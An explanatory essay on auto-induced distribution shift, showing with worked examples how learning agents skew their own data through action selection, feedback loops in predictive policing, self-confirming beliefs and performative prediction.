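# How a learning agent's own presence changes the environment it learns about

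## The agent, its data and the independence assumption

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions, receives data in return and uses the data to choose better actions later. Such programs play games, steer robots, set prices and pick the posts and videos that people see. Much of the theory behind them borrows from statistics, which is usually applied to populations or processes that would be the same if nobody were studying them. The standard theory of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) makes similar assumptions. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), it assumes that the environment's dynamics do not change over time and that the agent is separate from its environment. Both assumptions are close enough to true for a program that plays chess against a fixed opponent, but not for one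 that recommends videos to millions of people, because its recommendations change what people watch, which is the data it learns from.

When a user opens an imaginary video site, its recommender predicts how many minutes the user would spend on each available video, shows the ten videos with the highest predictions, and records the minutes the user then watches. Every night the engineers retrain the predictor on the accumulated log. The log covers only videos that the recommender chose to show, and the users in it may have spent months on a site that the recommender arranged for them.

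### Policies, environments and histories

The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the basic terms in a form general enough to cover this site. At each step *k* the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For the recommender, the action is the list of ten videos, the observation is what the user does with it, and the reward is the number of minutes watched. A history $h_k$ lists all actions and percepts up to step *k*. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action, so it stands for everything that produces the agent's observations and rewards: the users, the videos, the rest of the internet. Together a policy and an environment fix the probability of every possible history:

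$$P_\mu^\pi(h_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\;\mu(e_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)$$

Suppose, to simplify, that the site shows one video at a time. On a user's first visit, the policy picks a cooking video with probability 0.8, and users of this sort finish that video half the time. The history "cooking video, finished" then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the engineers install a policy that picks the cooking video with probability 0.2, this probability drops to 0.1, even though the users haven't changed. How often an event appears in the log depends on both the policy and the environment, so it is a mistake to read the log as a description of the users alone.

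Using this product also assumes a clean line between the two kinds of term. The thesis calls this the dualistic model, in which the agent affects the environment only through its actions and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent decoupled. According to the thesis, the model is accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world.

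### What independence buys

Most guarantees in machine learning rest on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each data point is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes the textbook protocol. The learner receives *n* labelled examples, drawn i.i.d. from an unknown distribution, and returns a prediction rule. The rule then has to predict the labels of new examples from the same distribution.

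What the assumption buys is a link between past error and future error. Write $\hat L$ for the rule's average error on the *n* examples and $L$ for its expected error on new ones, with errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a rule chosen without looking at those examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L\le\hat L+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.039. A rule that erred on 10% of the examples will, with 95% confidence, err on no more than about 14% of future cases. If the learner uses the same examples to pick the best of *M* candidate rules, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$, and for a thousand candidates the margin grows from 0.039 to about 0.070. This modest increase helps explain why the independence assumption is so popular.

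Stationarity is a weaker requirement. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines a process as strictly stationary when a stretch of any given length has the same joint distribution no matter when it begins. Successive data points may still depend on each other, as one day's temperature depends on the day before. This definition applies to a stream of data, whereas an *environment* is stationary if its response to a given situation and action does not change over time. An agent in a stationary environment can still produce a non-stationary stream of data, because learning can lead it to act differently in March than it did in January.

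### What fails when the policy changes, and what fails when the environment reacts

Seldin notes two ways the i.i.d. assumption can fail. One is that the training examples depend on each other. The average error on past examples may then approach the expected error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or not at all. If a thousand examples are all copies of a single observation, the learner has a sample of one. Agents' data always carry some risk of such dependence. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that consecutive samples in reinforcement learning are correlated because each state depends on the previous state and action, and that the problem is especially serious for robots, whose states evolve continuously through physical dynamics.

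The assumption also fails when new data follow a different distribution from the old. Seldin notes that generalisation guarantees therefore do not apply where a deployed algorithm changes the environment it operates in. For example, a program may predict congestion on a network link quite well from past data, but its predictions no longer hold once the operator reroutes traffic in response to them.

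The factorisation makes it possible to be more exact about this. Suppose first that the policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and the environment stays put. In the ratio of the new probability of a history to the old one, all the environment terms cancel:

$$\frac{P_\mu^{\pi'}(h_t)}{P_\mu^{\pi}(h_t)}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi'(a_k\mid h_{k-1})}{\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})}$$

Suppose a recommender's watch-time predictions are off by an average of 2 minutes for cooking videos and 10 minutes for chess lectures. Under a policy that shows cooking 90% of the time and chess 10%, the average error is 2.8 minutes. If the policy switches to 90% chess and 10% cooking, the average error rises to 9.2 minutes, with the same predictor and the same viewers. The old average is no longer a good estimate of future error, but the log's data on each kind of video is still correct. An engineer who knows both policies can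 compute the new average from the old log by counting each chess record nine times and each cooking record one-ninth of a time. This works only if the old policy showed some chess, because otherwise the log has no chess records to reweight.

Wibowo and colleagues discuss a fuller version of this ratio, which adds a factor for differences between two sets of dynamics. They insist that a shift in the policy factor is not evidence that the environment has changed, because ordinary learning can cause it.

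Now suppose the environment reacts. After months of cooking videos, viewers are tired of them and watch 5 minutes of a video they would once have watched for 12. The predictor's estimate is still 12 minutes, so its error for the same user and the same video has changed. Reweighting the old log can't correct this, because the log contains no data from viewers who were tired of cooking videos.

Whether an environment counts as stationary depends partly on what the learner keeps track of. If the description of a situation includes everything the user has watched so far, perhaps viewers who had watched fifty cooking videos would always have stopped after 5 minutes, and the environment never changed. Because $\mu$ takes the whole history as input, it can account for many reactions to what the agent has done. Meulemans and colleagues go further by including the policies of all other agents in each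 agent's "personal environment". But $\mu$ does not take the agent's own policy as input. If somebody reads the recommender's code and responds before it has shown any videos, each policy faces a different $\mu$, and we can no longer vary one kind of term while holding the other fixed.

Guarantees can also rest on assumptions other than i.i.d. data. Meulemans and colleagues restate a classical theorem about a Bayesian learner that spreads its belief over many candidate environments. If the true environment has positive prior probability, the learner's predictions converge to the correct ones along the histories that its own policy generates. The theorem requires neither independence nor stationarity, but its condition on the prior is hard to satisfy when the environment contains other learners.

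### Conditioning and intervening

Structural causal models can describe what an agent's presence changes, because they represent what happens when somebody alters one thing and leaves the rest alone. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) adopts its definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model has four parts: background variables that the model does not explain, a probability distribution over them, the variables of interest, and for each variable of interest a function that computes its value from other variables and background factors. *Conditioning* on X = x means looking only at the cases in which X happened to take the value x. *Intervening*, written do(X = x), means replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and letting everything else run as before.

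A well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones shows how far apart the results can be. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the totals, and *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) gives the breakdown by size of stone:

| | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% success (87 patients) | 87% success (270 patients) |
| Large stones | 73% success (263 patients) | 69% success (80 patients) |
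| All patients | 78% success (350 patients) | 83% success (350 patients) |

Surgery did better on both small and large stones, but worse overall. The doctors considered stone size when choosing a treatment, and three-quarters of the surgical patients had large stones, which are harder to treat. The conditional probabilities in the bottom row are the right numbers for guessing how a stranger's treatment went, knowing only that they had surgery.

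A hospital deciding which treatment to give everyone needs the interventional probabilities instead. If stone size is the only common cause of treatment and outcome, the formula is the one that *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) applies to these data:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Small stones make up 51% of all cases and large ones 49%. Weighting the success rates by these shares gives 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73, or about 83%, for surgery and 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69, or about 78%, for the puncture. Before this weighting, the two figures were the other way round. A randomised trial would estimate the weighted figures directly, because assigning treatment by coin toss instead of the doctor's judgement removes the effect of stone size on treatment.

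### The world with the agent and the world without it

Deploying an agent is an intervention of this kind. Bareinboim and colleagues write do(π) for the operation that removes whatever used to determine the actions and installs the policy π instead. The influence of an agent's presence is then the difference between two worlds at the same moment, one with the agent deployed and one with it absent. For the average of some quantity Y at time t:

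$$I_t=E[Y_t\mid do(\pi)]-E[Y_t\mid do(\varnothing)]$$

where ∅ stands for the agent's absence. An average can hide a lot (total watch time might stay the same while everyone moves to one genre), so a full comparison would take in the whole distribution. Absence also needs spelling out. The video site must show its visitors something, and a list of the newest uploads is a different baseline from a page that human editors put together. The size of the influence depends on which of them one has in mind.

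A comparison of before and after does not measure this quantity, because the world would have changed anyway. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) draws the same distinction in asking whether patterns change "naturally or in response to our automated tools". Suppose users watched 40 minutes a day in the month before the recommender's launch and 52 minutes three months later. Suppose also that the site kept showing the newest uploads to a randomly chosen group, who now watch 46 minutes. Six of the twelve extra minutes are then drift, perhaps because winter has come, and the other six are the recommender's influence. Even this estimate may be wrong, because if video makers have begun to produce what the recommender favours, the comparison group sees those videos too, and its 46 minutes already include some of the recommender's influence. Separating drift from influence is harder still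 without a comparison group, and Wibowo and colleagues leave the problem of identifying the source of a shift from interaction data alone to future research.

Influence matters most to a learner when it reaches the learner's own data, an effect that goes by the name of auto-induced distributional shift. In the case of the recommender it can get there by five routes:

- Through its actions, the recommender determines which videos get a watch-time record at all, and so which facts about its users it is able to learn.
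- Through published predictions, such as a "likely hit" badge on a video, it draws viewers to the video and moves the very watch time it is forecasting.
- Through other learners, such as video makers who study their own statistics and the recommenders of rival sites, its behaviour comes back to it as a changed supply of videos and changed viewing habits.
- Through anticipation by others, as when a studio that knows the ranking rule recuts a series before release, its policy has effects before it has taken any action.
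- Through being part of the world, as a program on physical machines whose own future choices help to determine the watch times it predicts, it falls within its own subject matter, which is the starting point for research on embedded agency.

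## How actions select the data an agent learns from

An agent can skew its own data without changing its environment. Even if the video site's viewers had fixed tastes, a recommender that learns from its own log would keep choosing videos based partly on its earlier choices.

### How small errors compound

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert. To teach a program to drive, engineers might record camera images and a human's steering over many laps, then train the program to predict the steering from the images. On new laps driven by the same human, its predictions might be right 99% of the time. But when the program drives, its steering determines which images it receives next. One bad turn can take the car to the edge of the track, where the human never drove, so the program has no examples of how to steer from there.

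The cost of such slips can grow with the square of the task's length, as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed. Suppose the task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the rule's error rate at step t in the situations that the expert meets, and let e be the average of these rates. Until its first error the learner meets the same situations as the expert, so the chance that the first error comes at step t is at most $e_t$. After that the expert's data guarantee nothing, and in the worst case the learner pays the full cost at every remaining step:

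$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\;=\;T^2e$$

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 bad steps, which is the maximum possible, so it rules out nothing. If the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is $1-0.99^t$. Summing this over the 100 steps gives about 37 expected bad steps, compared with one if errors had no effect on later inputs.

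A learner that can stumble back onto the right path does a little better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a program that predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before. In training it receives the correct previous symbol, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With two possible symbols, one error makes every later prediction wrong until a second error happens to put things right. The expected number of mistakes is

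$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac12$$

or about 29 for the same e and T. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. At e = 0.001, a learner that never recovers averages 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200.

### Labels for the learner's own situations

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, has an expert label the situations that the learner itself runs into. The expert first performs the task, and the learner fits a rule to the expert's choices. Then the learner performs the task, making mistakes, and the expert marks the right action for each situation that came up. The learner fits a new rule to all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

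The bound for this method depends on u, the most that one wrong action by the learner can add to the total cost when an expert handles the rest of the task. If the learner acts for the first t steps of one run and the first t − 1 steps of another, and the expert finishes both, the runs differ by a single choice of the learner's. That choice adds at most u to the cost, and only when it is an error. Adding these differences over all T steps gives an extra cost of at most uTe, where e is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. With u = 5, e = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 5.

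To make e small in those situations, Ross and colleagues use a result from online learning. They treat each round as a test on the situations the current rule produces. With some algorithms, the average loss over many rounds is guaranteed to approach that of the best single rule in hindsight. At least one rule in the series must then do nearly that well on the situations it produces. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

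The bound grows linearly only if the expert can recover from the rule's mistakes. If a mistake sends the car off a cliff, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Steering may also be harder to learn at the edge of the track than in the middle, so a rule's e under DAgger can exceed its e on the expert's laps. Later theorists have disputed how general the advantage of interaction is, because they found settings in which learning from the expert's data alone needs no more demonstrations than the best interactive method.

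Ross and colleagues trained a controller for a racing game in which the kart could fall off a floating track. Training on more of the human's laps did not help, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With one lap of training per round, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off after 15 rounds, while an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still led to about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one, with no example of how to get free.

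On handwriting recognition, by contrast, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of the program's input was an image, which its mistakes couldn't change. Its earlier output supplied only a small part of the next input, the previous letter.

### Records that follow the patrols

Most agents have no expert to tell them what they should have done, so they learn only how their own choices turned out. Predictive policing software, for example, forecasts crime from past records to guide patrols, which then produce many of the new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with two districts, A and B, and one officer. Each morning the officer picks a past record at random and patrols the district it came from. If the officer sees a crime there, it is added to the records, but nothing is added from the other district.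 The crime rates stay fixed throughout, and the aim is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, each district's share of the records settles at a random value. When the log starts with one record from each district, every final split is equally likely. A department that ended up with 80% of its records from A could easily conclude that A was more dangerous.

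Suppose instead that an officer sees a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. A fair division would give B 52.4% of the patrols. If p is B's share of the existing records, the chance that the next record comes from B is

$$\frac{0.11\,p}{0.11\,p+0.10\,(1-p)}$$

which exceeds p whenever both districts have records. The patrols reproduce the old share, and B's slightly higher crime rate adds a little on top each time:

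| B's share of existing records | Chance that the next record is from B | The same with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols, with probability 1. Because the rates are so close, B's share reaches 90% only after more than 300 billion records on the model's average path, if A and B start with ten records each. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in two Oakland districts, using estimates of drug use and giving each record a 1% chance of deletion per round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on one district, although it had only 56.7% of the two districts' crime.

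Reports from residents help, because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If they count for as much as the officer's discoveries, the paper's formula gives B a final share of 53.6% in the example, close to the right answer. This optimistically assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

The department can correct for this by discarding new records from each place in proportion to how often the officer goes there. If 90% of patrols go to B, it discards 90% of the new records from B and 10% of those from A. If p is the share of patrols that go to B, a patrol produces a usable record from B with probability p × 0.11 × (1 − p) and one from A with probability (1 − p) × 0.10 × p. Both probabilities contain the factor p(1 − p), so usable records from B and A arrive in the ratio 11 to 10 on average, however the patrols are split. The department could also keep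 every record and weight it by one over the probability of sending the officer to that place. Survey statisticians do this with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

Ensign and colleagues also tried the filter on PredPol, a commercial program, changing only its input data. Over simulated years, its forecasts then fluctuated noisily around the right ratio. The filter can only correct for where officers go. If they are quicker to record an offence in one district than in the other, the filter doesn't remove that bias. It also fails once one district has all the patrols, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the filter discards every new record.

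### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

A department that never patrols A can go on believing anything about it. Game theorists have studied such beliefs under the name "self-confirming equilibrium". *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines the term. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium, the more familiar concept, also requires correct beliefs about those situations. It is surprisingly hard to say when the two lead to the same outcome. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of the original theorems on this question.

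The same thing can happen to a single agent with no opponents. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent with beliefs about which causal model is true. They define a steady state as a belief and an action where the action is best given the belief and its results leave the belief unchanged.

Their example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn because it is certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe's false model and the true one both predict a sunrise after the ritual, so the belief survives each sunrise and the tribe repeats the ritual the next day. Skipping the ritual once would refute the belief, because the sun would rise when the false model predicts darkness. But the tribe expects a day with the ritual to be worth 9 and a day without it to be worth 0, so it expects to lose 9 by skipping it and, being certain, expects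 to learn nothing.

An agent can be certain of a false belief and still discover the error. Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras, sure that this will reduce their number. The locals breed cobras for the money, the population grows, and the governor discovers the mistake. This is possible because the false model and the true one predict different results for the action that looked best.

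Feedback can also prevent an agent from ever settling on one behaviour. Suppose two levers each pay out half the time, but the agent assumes that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, and doesn't know which is which. It pulls the right lever for a while and wins half the time. This suggests that the left lever is the better one, so the agent switches. It wins half the time there too, so it switches back. Halpern and colleagues show that such an agent keeps switching for ever.

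This agent has a second problem besides missing data, which is that the truth is not among the models it considers. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, cover both problems with one definition. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and it believes only in those of its candidate models that best fit the data its strategy produces. For a single agent that receives no private signals, the misfit of model θ under strategy σ is

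$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_{x}\sigma(x)\;E\!\left[\ln\frac{Q(Y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(Y\mid x)}\right]$$

where σ(x) is the probability of taking action x, Q is the true distribution of the outcome Y, and $Q_\theta$ is the model's. An action that the agent never takes has σ(x) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so a model may be as wrong as it likes about that action and still fit perfectly. If the truth is among the candidates, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming one. If it isn't, the agent can be wrong even about actions that it takes all the time.

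Esponda and Pouzo consider a seller who can charge 2 or 10. On average, 34 units sell at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller thinks sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, and is sure that a lies between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3. This line matches sales at that price exactly but predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. If the seller always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts a revenue above 50 at the low price, so the seller lowers it. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that a = 40 and b = 3⅓. With those values, the seller expects a revenue of about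 67 at either price. The seller therefore keeps charging both prices and never learns that one earns more than three times as much as the other.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a misinformed learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into an equilibrium of this kind. Their result doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle down, and for the agent with the two levers it never does.

### Learning from another agent's experience

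Many learning programs have no explicit list of candidate models. A neural network trained to play a game estimates the value of every available action, and when its data hardly cover an action, it extrapolates from the others. Whether its errors get corrected depends on who chooses the actions. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish online learning, where the agent tries out its own policies, from off-policy learning, where it uses data that another policy or agent generated.

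Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained pairs of agents on Atari video games to compare active and passive learning (*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In each pair, the active agent chose every action, and the passive agent learned from the same data in the same order. The passive agent had the same design and differed only in its random starting weights. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn what the active ones learned. By the middle of training, the two agents in a pair rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average.

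If the active agent overrates an action, it takes the action, scores badly and lowers its estimate. The passive agent can keep overrating an action that the active agent rates poorly, because the data rarely include that action's results.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped training an agent partway through, let it keep playing, and trained a copy of it on the resulting data. The copy started with the same weights, so it was initially as good as the original, and the data came from its own initial policy. It still quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

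Ostrovski and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. These agents learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, so errors could compound. But passive agents that used the active agent's estimates as targets still mostly failed. Training the passive agents more on the same data worsened their performance. The passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's when the active agent took more random actions, and also when the two shared most of their network's layers. These results suggest that the data covered alternative actions poorly and that the network extrapolated too freely. The most direct evidence came from mixing in data from the passive agent's own play. The gap shrank substantially when this made up 10–20% of the data, and closed at 50%.

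These results date from 2021, and most of the detailed tests used four Atari games, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about how current systems perform. The paper conjectures that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data, which goes further than its experiments do. It also cites earlier work in which agents learned well from a fixed log, and suggests they succeeded because that log was much larger, with 200 million moves compared with the most recent million.

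### Reweighting and exploration

Engineers who can't let a new policy loose can still try to estimate its value by reweighting an old policy's log, as in the earlier example of cooking videos and chess lectures. The general method is called importance weighting, and the weights in the policing correction are another case of it. If the log holds n independent choices $a_i$ by policy π, with rewards $r_i$, the estimate for a new policy π′ is

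$$\hat V(\pi')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi'(a_i)}{\pi(a_i)}\,r_i$$

It is right on average, because an action turns up in the log with probability π(a), which cancels the denominator and leaves π′(a).

An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise when it is based on few records. Suppose the recommender showed chess lectures on 1% of 10,000 visits, and the engineers want to estimate how long people would watch if it showed only chess lectures. Only about 100 visits are relevant. If watch times vary by about 10 minutes between visits, the average over those 100 is uncertain by about 1 minute. If all 10,000 visits had shown chess lectures, the uncertainty would be about 0.1 minutes.

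The problem is far worse for long sequences, because the ratios multiply. Suppose the old policy chose between two videos by coin toss and the new one always picks the first. On average, only one in 1,024 logged sequences of ten visits matches the new policy, and that sequence has a weight of 1,024. For sequences of thirty visits, about one in a billion matches.

If the old policy never showed chess lectures, the log contains no chess visits to reweight. The log would be the same whether viewers would watch chess lectures for 2 minutes or 20, so nothing computed from it can distinguish the two cases. Without further assumptions, the engineers can only set limits on a policy's average visit length. If every visit lasts between 0 and 60 minutes and cooking videos average 12, a policy that shows chess and cooking equally often must average between 6 and 36 minutes. To narrow that range, the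 engineers would have to assume something more, such as that viewers watch chess lectures for about as long as lectures on Go.

The site could instead show some chess. If viewers would watch it for 2 minutes instead of 12, showing it on 1% of visits would reduce average viewing time by 0.1 minutes per visit, and 10,000 visits would give the 100 missing records. Occasional random choices are much less useful when the agent must take several steps to reach the informative situation. A policy that picks a particular unusual action 1% of the time will pick it five times in a row about once in ten billion attempts. Exploration supplies data, but an agent can still draw the wrong conclusions from it. The seller with the wrong demand curve had data on both prices and still misjudged them.

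An agent may also not choose to explore. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried actions "superstitions" and find that getting rid of them takes enough experiments with those actions. But an agent uses its present beliefs to decide whether an experiment is worthwhile, and if it is certain of a false model, it will put the value of the information at zero. Halpern and colleagues suggest an agent that gives each action some probability of producing a result that none of its models can explain, and puts a value on such a result. Even this agent explores mainly when its known options are poor, so it would have little reason to explore in the position of the tribe, which is satisfied because the sun rises every morning.

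## How predictions change what they predict

In the patrol model, the forecasts changed only the records, because the crime rates stayed fixed. Many forecasts also change the outcome itself. If a navigation service reports that a side road is clear after a concert, thousands of drivers take it and it jams, which makes the forecast self-defeating. A bank's forecast that a loan applicant is likely to default is self-fulfilling, because the bank then charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

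Judging such forecasts by whether they came true can be misleading. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. When the first forecasts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the death then counts as a correct forecast. When the second forecasts that a patient will probably be back in hospital soon, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it, and the forecast counts as an error. The first model would score higher on accuracy, although the second helped its patient.

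### Can a published forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. He thought a forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and therefore the outcome, necessarily invalidating the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that a formal reply came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. All three argued that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the public's reaction in advance.

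Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters rally to the underdog. The candidate loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If a newspaper publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%. If it publishes 55%, the candidate gets 57.5%. But if it publishes 56⅔%, the candidate loses 3⅓ points and the forecast is exactly right.

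Such a forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Write ŷ for the forecast and y = R(ŷ) for the outcome it leads to, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A correct forecast is a fixed point of R, a value with ŷ = R(ŷ). The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when the forecast is 0, because the outcome can't be lower than 0, and at most zero when the forecast is 1, because the outcome can't be higher than 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point under the same continuity condition.

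The argument fails if R jumps. Suppose every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is ½ or more, and takes it otherwise. Any forecast of ½ or more then leads to an empty road, and any lower forecast leads to a jam. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Real drivers differ in how much risk of a jam they will accept, so a large crowd's response is probably smoother.

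Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, which depends on how much people believe the forecast. If the underdog effect in the election is half as strong as the newspaper thinks, the newspaper's forecast of 56⅔% leads to a result of 58⅓%, and the correct forecast would have been 58%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model, an economy with uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

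In some situations, more than one forecast would prove correct if it were made. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and gives bank runs as an example. If depositors fully believe the forecaster, a forecast of a run comes true and so does a forecast of calm. The forecaster therefore can't use accuracy to choose between them, a problem that comes up again with conditional forecasts.

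### Stable and optimal predictors

Machine learning adds two complications to the problem of 1954. A program makes many individual predictions from the same set of adjustable parameters, and usually no setting of them would predict perfectly even if nobody reacted. An earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for this case. Its *distribution map* takes the predictor's parameters, θ, to D(θ), the distribution of the data that result from deploying that predictor. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ). The basic framework assumes that the map stays fixed, so deploying the same predictor next year would produce the same distribution as deploying it today.

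If ℓ(z; θ) is the predictor's loss on a data point z, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$PR(\theta)=E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A predictor is *performatively optimal* if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

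In the second definition the data stay the same while the search runs over θ. In the first, every candidate faces its own data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. (A second type of coin mirrors the first, and the same θ must be used for both.) The two probabilities are both 0.75 when θ = 0.25, so refitting θ to the resulting flips would not change it. This stable predictor's average squared error is 0.1875.

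The optimal predictor has θ = ⅓. It predicts an 83.3% chance of heads, but the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.1833, because the overstated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. This reduces the loss by more than the overstatement adds. Predictors can therefore gain from steering outcomes, which matters later for learners that improve their scores by changing their data.

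A small change in θ generally affects performative risk both by changing how well the predictor fits the present data and by changing the data. At a stable point, no small change can improve the fit, but one might still lower the loss by changing the data. An engineer who looks only at the present data can't see this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable predictor produces never give a reason to change it. The mistaken beliefs in self-confirming equilibria persist for much the same reason.

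Checking that a predictor is stable is also much easier than checking that it is optimal. Engineers can check stability by deploying the predictor, collecting data and seeing whether retraining would change it. To check optimality, they need to know how every other candidate would do on the data its own deployment would produce, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

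### When retraining settles down

In practice, engineers usually deal with shifting data by retraining: they deploy a predictor, fit a new one to the resulting data, deploy that, and so on. In the coin example, a predictor that starts by announcing 50% moves to 70%, 74%, 74.8% and so on towards 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges in this way if the data don't react too strongly. The condition involves three quantities:

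- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the predictor changes. If two predictors differ by a distance of 1, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The curvature γ is a lower limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as θ changes. A loss shaped like a steep bowl has a large γ, and a straight line has γ = 0.
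- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by a distance of 1.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable predictor, and after k rounds of retraining

$$\|\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\|\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|$$

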